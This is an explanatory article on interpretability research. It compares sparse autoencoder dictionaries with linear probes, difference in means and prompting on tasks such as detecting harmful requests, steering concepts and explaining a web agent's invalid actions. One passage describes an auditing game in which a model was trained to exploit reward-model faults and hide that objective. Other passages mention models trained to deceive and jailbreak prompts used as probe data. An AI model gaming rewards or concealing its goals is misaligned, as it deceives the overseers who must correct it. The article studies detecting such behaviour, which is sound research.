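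Companies that keep their models' parameters private can still release a method for open models, as Anthropic did with its natural language autoencoders. That allowed Lek and colleagues to test the method independently, but only on the open models, so the findings about Claude remain unchecked. A company could also let outsiders test its own model, without releasing the parameters, by running experiments they design. The outsiders would send in the texts, the edits and their predictions, and the company would return the model's answers. They would still have to trust the company to run the experiments as requested.

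## Whether a located concept can be detected and changed better than by simpler methods

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can have good labels and a low reconstruction error without being useful. In 2025 several groups therefore tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, and compared them with methods that need less compute and assume much less about how a model represents concepts.

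### Why a real representation should do well

If a dictionary entry is the model's own representation of harmful intent, it should be active on harmful requests however they are worded, and changing it should change how the model responds. We can't assume the same of a linear probe, because training finds whatever direction best separates the labelled examples, and that direction may depend on accidents of the data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found such an accident in their first set of prompts. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by classifying prompts with question marks as harmless.

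On data similar to its training data, a probe has an advantage over a dictionary because it learns from labels and the dictionary doesn't. Unfamiliar data is a fairer test because accidental patterns in the training data no longer help the probe. If the dictionary still does worse, that is evidence that its entries don't capture harmful intent well, though the model may have no single representation of harmful intent to find.

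### Harmful requests in new disguises

Smith and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model, to tell whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and labelled them "harmful" even when the jailbreak worked. They put others inside instructions that made them innocent, such as a request to count the words. The training set had 4,046 examples. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came from other collections and included new jailbreaks and innocent instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals.

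They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The plain linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Single entries from the original dictionaries did much worse, even on the training set. Probes that combined about 20 entries did well on familiar data but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the dictionaries further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

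Part of the problem is that a dictionary's reconstruction can leave out information that hardly matters on familiar data but matters on unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained linear probes on activations rebuilt by the original dictionaries, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. A probe with the resulting score on unfamiliar data would rank about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 or fewer for a probe on the real activations.

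Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. In hindsight, they weren't sure that such a dictionary should beat a probe on this task. The probe was also already almost perfect, which left little room for improvement.

### Probes on 113 data sets

A result from one task could fail to hold for others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from recognising basketball players to judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. The paper shares two authors with DeepMind's study, so the two aren't fully independent.

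For each task, they found the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on only those entries. They then imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and uses it on new data. If dictionary probes are valuable, adding them to the methods tried should improve the practitioner's results.

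With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance because a method sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one class rare, or mislabeling up to half the training examples. The dictionary probes still did not meaningfully improve performance on average. On eight tasks with unfamiliar test data, they often did worse than ordinary probes.

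An entry's label can be accurate for English text but not for other languages. An entry for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English text. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it was inactive on the French phrase. Not every entry has this problem, since the Golden Gate Bridge entry in Claude 3 Sonnet was active in several languages, but a label written from English examples wouldn't reveal it.

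The most favourable result for dictionaries concerned grammar. One entry seemed to be active on ungrammatical text, but its activity often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the official label for 25%. On those sentences, the entry matched the majority much more often than a probe trained on the official labels did. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the entry must have done worse on the rest. An ordinary probe also helped the researchers find the mislabelled sentences.

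The comparison depends heavily on how good the rival method is. Dictionary probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary methods 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when the dictionary probes could use each entry's highest activation anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine tokens. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, early gains repeatedly disappeared during the project once the researchers had looked hard for a strong alternative, although they had wanted the dictionaries to win.

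### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

A real representation of a concept should let a researcher both detect the concept and change what the model does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the published labels of dictionary entries, so every concept had an entry that was supposed to represent it.

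For detection, a language model wrote passages that contained the concept, and passages that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, each method had to make the model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A judge model gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean

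3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that scores 2 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency gets 1.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
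| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary entry chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, much like the cat direction in the three-neuron example. It needs no large dictionary, and it beat the published dictionary entries at both detecting and changing concepts. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed themselves, was the only direction-based method that came close to matching fine-tuning.

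The dictionary's poor steering score against prompting is the result least relevant to whether it locates concepts. Companies train chat models to follow instructions, and a prompt doesn't show where in the model a concept is. The dictionary's loss to another direction in the same layer counts more against it. The detection scores also need careful interpretation, because counting words did nearly as well as the best methods. The passages probably contained obvious clues, so a method could detect a concept in them without finding the model's representation of it.

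The table also shows that the best direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. A concept of strength c adds c to the first, and something unrelated, of strength n, adds n to both, so the activation is (c + n, n). A probe along (1, −1) recovers c exactly because the unrelated part cancels out. But the concept lies along (1, 0), and adding (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which the concept doesn't affect. This may partly explain why linear probes were among the best detectors but among the worst at steering.

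### Choosing better entries

Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the dictionaries' performance. When they used labelled examples to choose the entries, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, almost closing the gap, but steering didn't improve.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched dictionary entries to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. An entry matched the tag "baseball" well if it was active in most posts with that tag and few without it. They then removed entries that had little measured influence on the model's output, kept the 50 best pairs of entry and tag, and chose a separate steering strength for each. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these entries worked almost as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

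So the low steering scores in *AxBench* partly reflect how Wu and colleagues chose the entries. But the new comparison favours the dictionary, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which it had the best entries, whereas Wu and colleagues fixed their concepts in advance. The LoRA score used for comparison comes from the original concepts, some of which may be harder. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs a lot of labelled text, so it loses the main advantage of a dictionary, which is that nobody has to label anything.

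### Searching without knowing the target

That advantage is the basis of another defence of dictionaries. An auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model, but doesn't know what, has no labelled examples to train a probe on. A dictionary provides a list of candidates to check. Smith and colleagues found the question marks in their data this way, and they aren't sure they would have noticed them otherwise.

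Simple methods can sometimes reveal a pattern in a dataset too. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a set of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. The dictionary entry that best separated the two was active mainly on punctuation, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe, trained on the same data, over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The probe was also most active on punctuation, so it would have given them the same clue.

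Anthropic tested more directly whether investigators could find unknown problems in a 2025 auditing game. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the faults of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams discovered the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, did not find it.

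The game shows that dictionaries can contribute to a successful audit, but not that they were necessary. The three successful teams had both the model's parameters and its training data, so the dictionaries alone can't explain their success. Semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was also a good alternative for finding the relevant training documents.

Semantic search only works if the auditor has the training data, so dictionaries might be more valuable when that data isn't available. But in the later benchmark with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help the AI agents even when the agents had no training data to search. Dictionaries may still help auditors find things that nobody would have thought to look for, but there is little evidence so far that they do this better than other methods.

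### An agent that clicks on missing buttons

Another case study, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026), compares several tools on a mistake Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made while carrying out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of available actions, but in 32.6% of 2,071 actions it chose something that wasn't on the list. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't among the available actions.

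A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted these mistakes with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Steering with a probe direction from a later position corrected up to 85% of the mistakes and turned 7% of valid actions into mistakes. At those rates, mistakes per 1,000 actions would fall from 326 to about 96. An action counts as corrected if it is on the list, even if it doesn't help with the task.

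The tools meant to explain the mistake did much worse. When Aghzal and colleagues adjusted attention heads and feed-forward blocks that seemed to be involved, the best combination fixed 8.9% of the mistakes. The sparse autoencoder entries that differed most between valid and invalid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. They suspect that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text misses concepts that arise only when a model acts in an environment.

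The probe direction seems to have depended partly on the format of the list of actions, and not only on the mistake, much as the living-room entry depended on English. When the researchers changed the list from JSON, a common data format, to a numbered list, both detection and steering became much less effective.

A few lines of ordinary code could handle this mistake more simply, by comparing each action with the list and making the model try again if the action isn't on it. The probe gives an earlier warning, but interpretability would be more valuable for mistakes that ordinary code can't recognise.

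### Judging tools by their use

Aghzal and colleagues cite Orgad and colleagues, who argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that the field needs to evaluate its findings by what people can do with them, and note that few have led to concrete improvements in performance. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier surveys for treating the field mainly as a science of observation, and collect more than 200 papers on practical applications. But the number of applications doesn't show how many of them work better than a simpler method.

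The best argument for judging located concepts by their usefulness is that nobody knows the true list of a model's concepts, while researchers can often check whether a request was harmful or a button existed. Such checks make it harder for researchers to fool themselves with plausible labels. But a useful method may not explain the model. The probe direction in the web agent corrected most of the mistakes without explaining them. An accurate account of how a model makes verbs agree might also have no practical use, because the model already makes them agree.

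Smith and colleagues thought an imperfect understanding could still be valuable, but that dictionaries should already make something new possible if they were eventually going to help with hard problems, such as detecting a model that hides its goals. After their own results and similar ones from other groups, they lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. They wrote that the field had probably invested too much in dictionaries, and that related tools such as transcoders were also unlikely to transform the field soon.

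DeepMind's team kept using dictionaries to explore unexplained behaviour, and later released *Gemma Scope 2*. Its research moved towards comparing models before and after training, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. In a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues described the change as a move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They now wanted to choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete tasks.

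### What a decisive comparison would look like

In a fair test, people who hadn't seen any dictionary would choose the concepts, so that the list favoured no method. Every method would get the same number of labelled examples, and in one version of the test they would get none. The methods would include prompting, word counts, linear probes, differences in means and random directions. The tasks would have to be hard enough that a plain probe didn't already score 0.999.

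A tool based on directions would have to use the same direction to detect a concept and to steer it. Researchers would fix that direction in advance, then test it on new languages, formats and jailbreaks. A direction that relied on English or on the layout of a list would fail. If dictionary entries kept working where probes and differences in means failed, that would be strong evidence that the entries were closer to the model's own representations.

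A separate test would measure whether a dictionary helps auditors find unknown problems. Researchers would train many models with different hidden faults and some with none, then randomly assign auditors to work with or without a dictionary. All the auditors would have semantic search and the other simple methods. If half the audits succeeded without a dictionary and three quarters with one, detecting the difference reliably would take about 60 audits in each group. Four human teams are far too few for this, but AI agents could run that many audits. The models without faults would show how often a dictionary leads an auditor to report a problem that isn't there.
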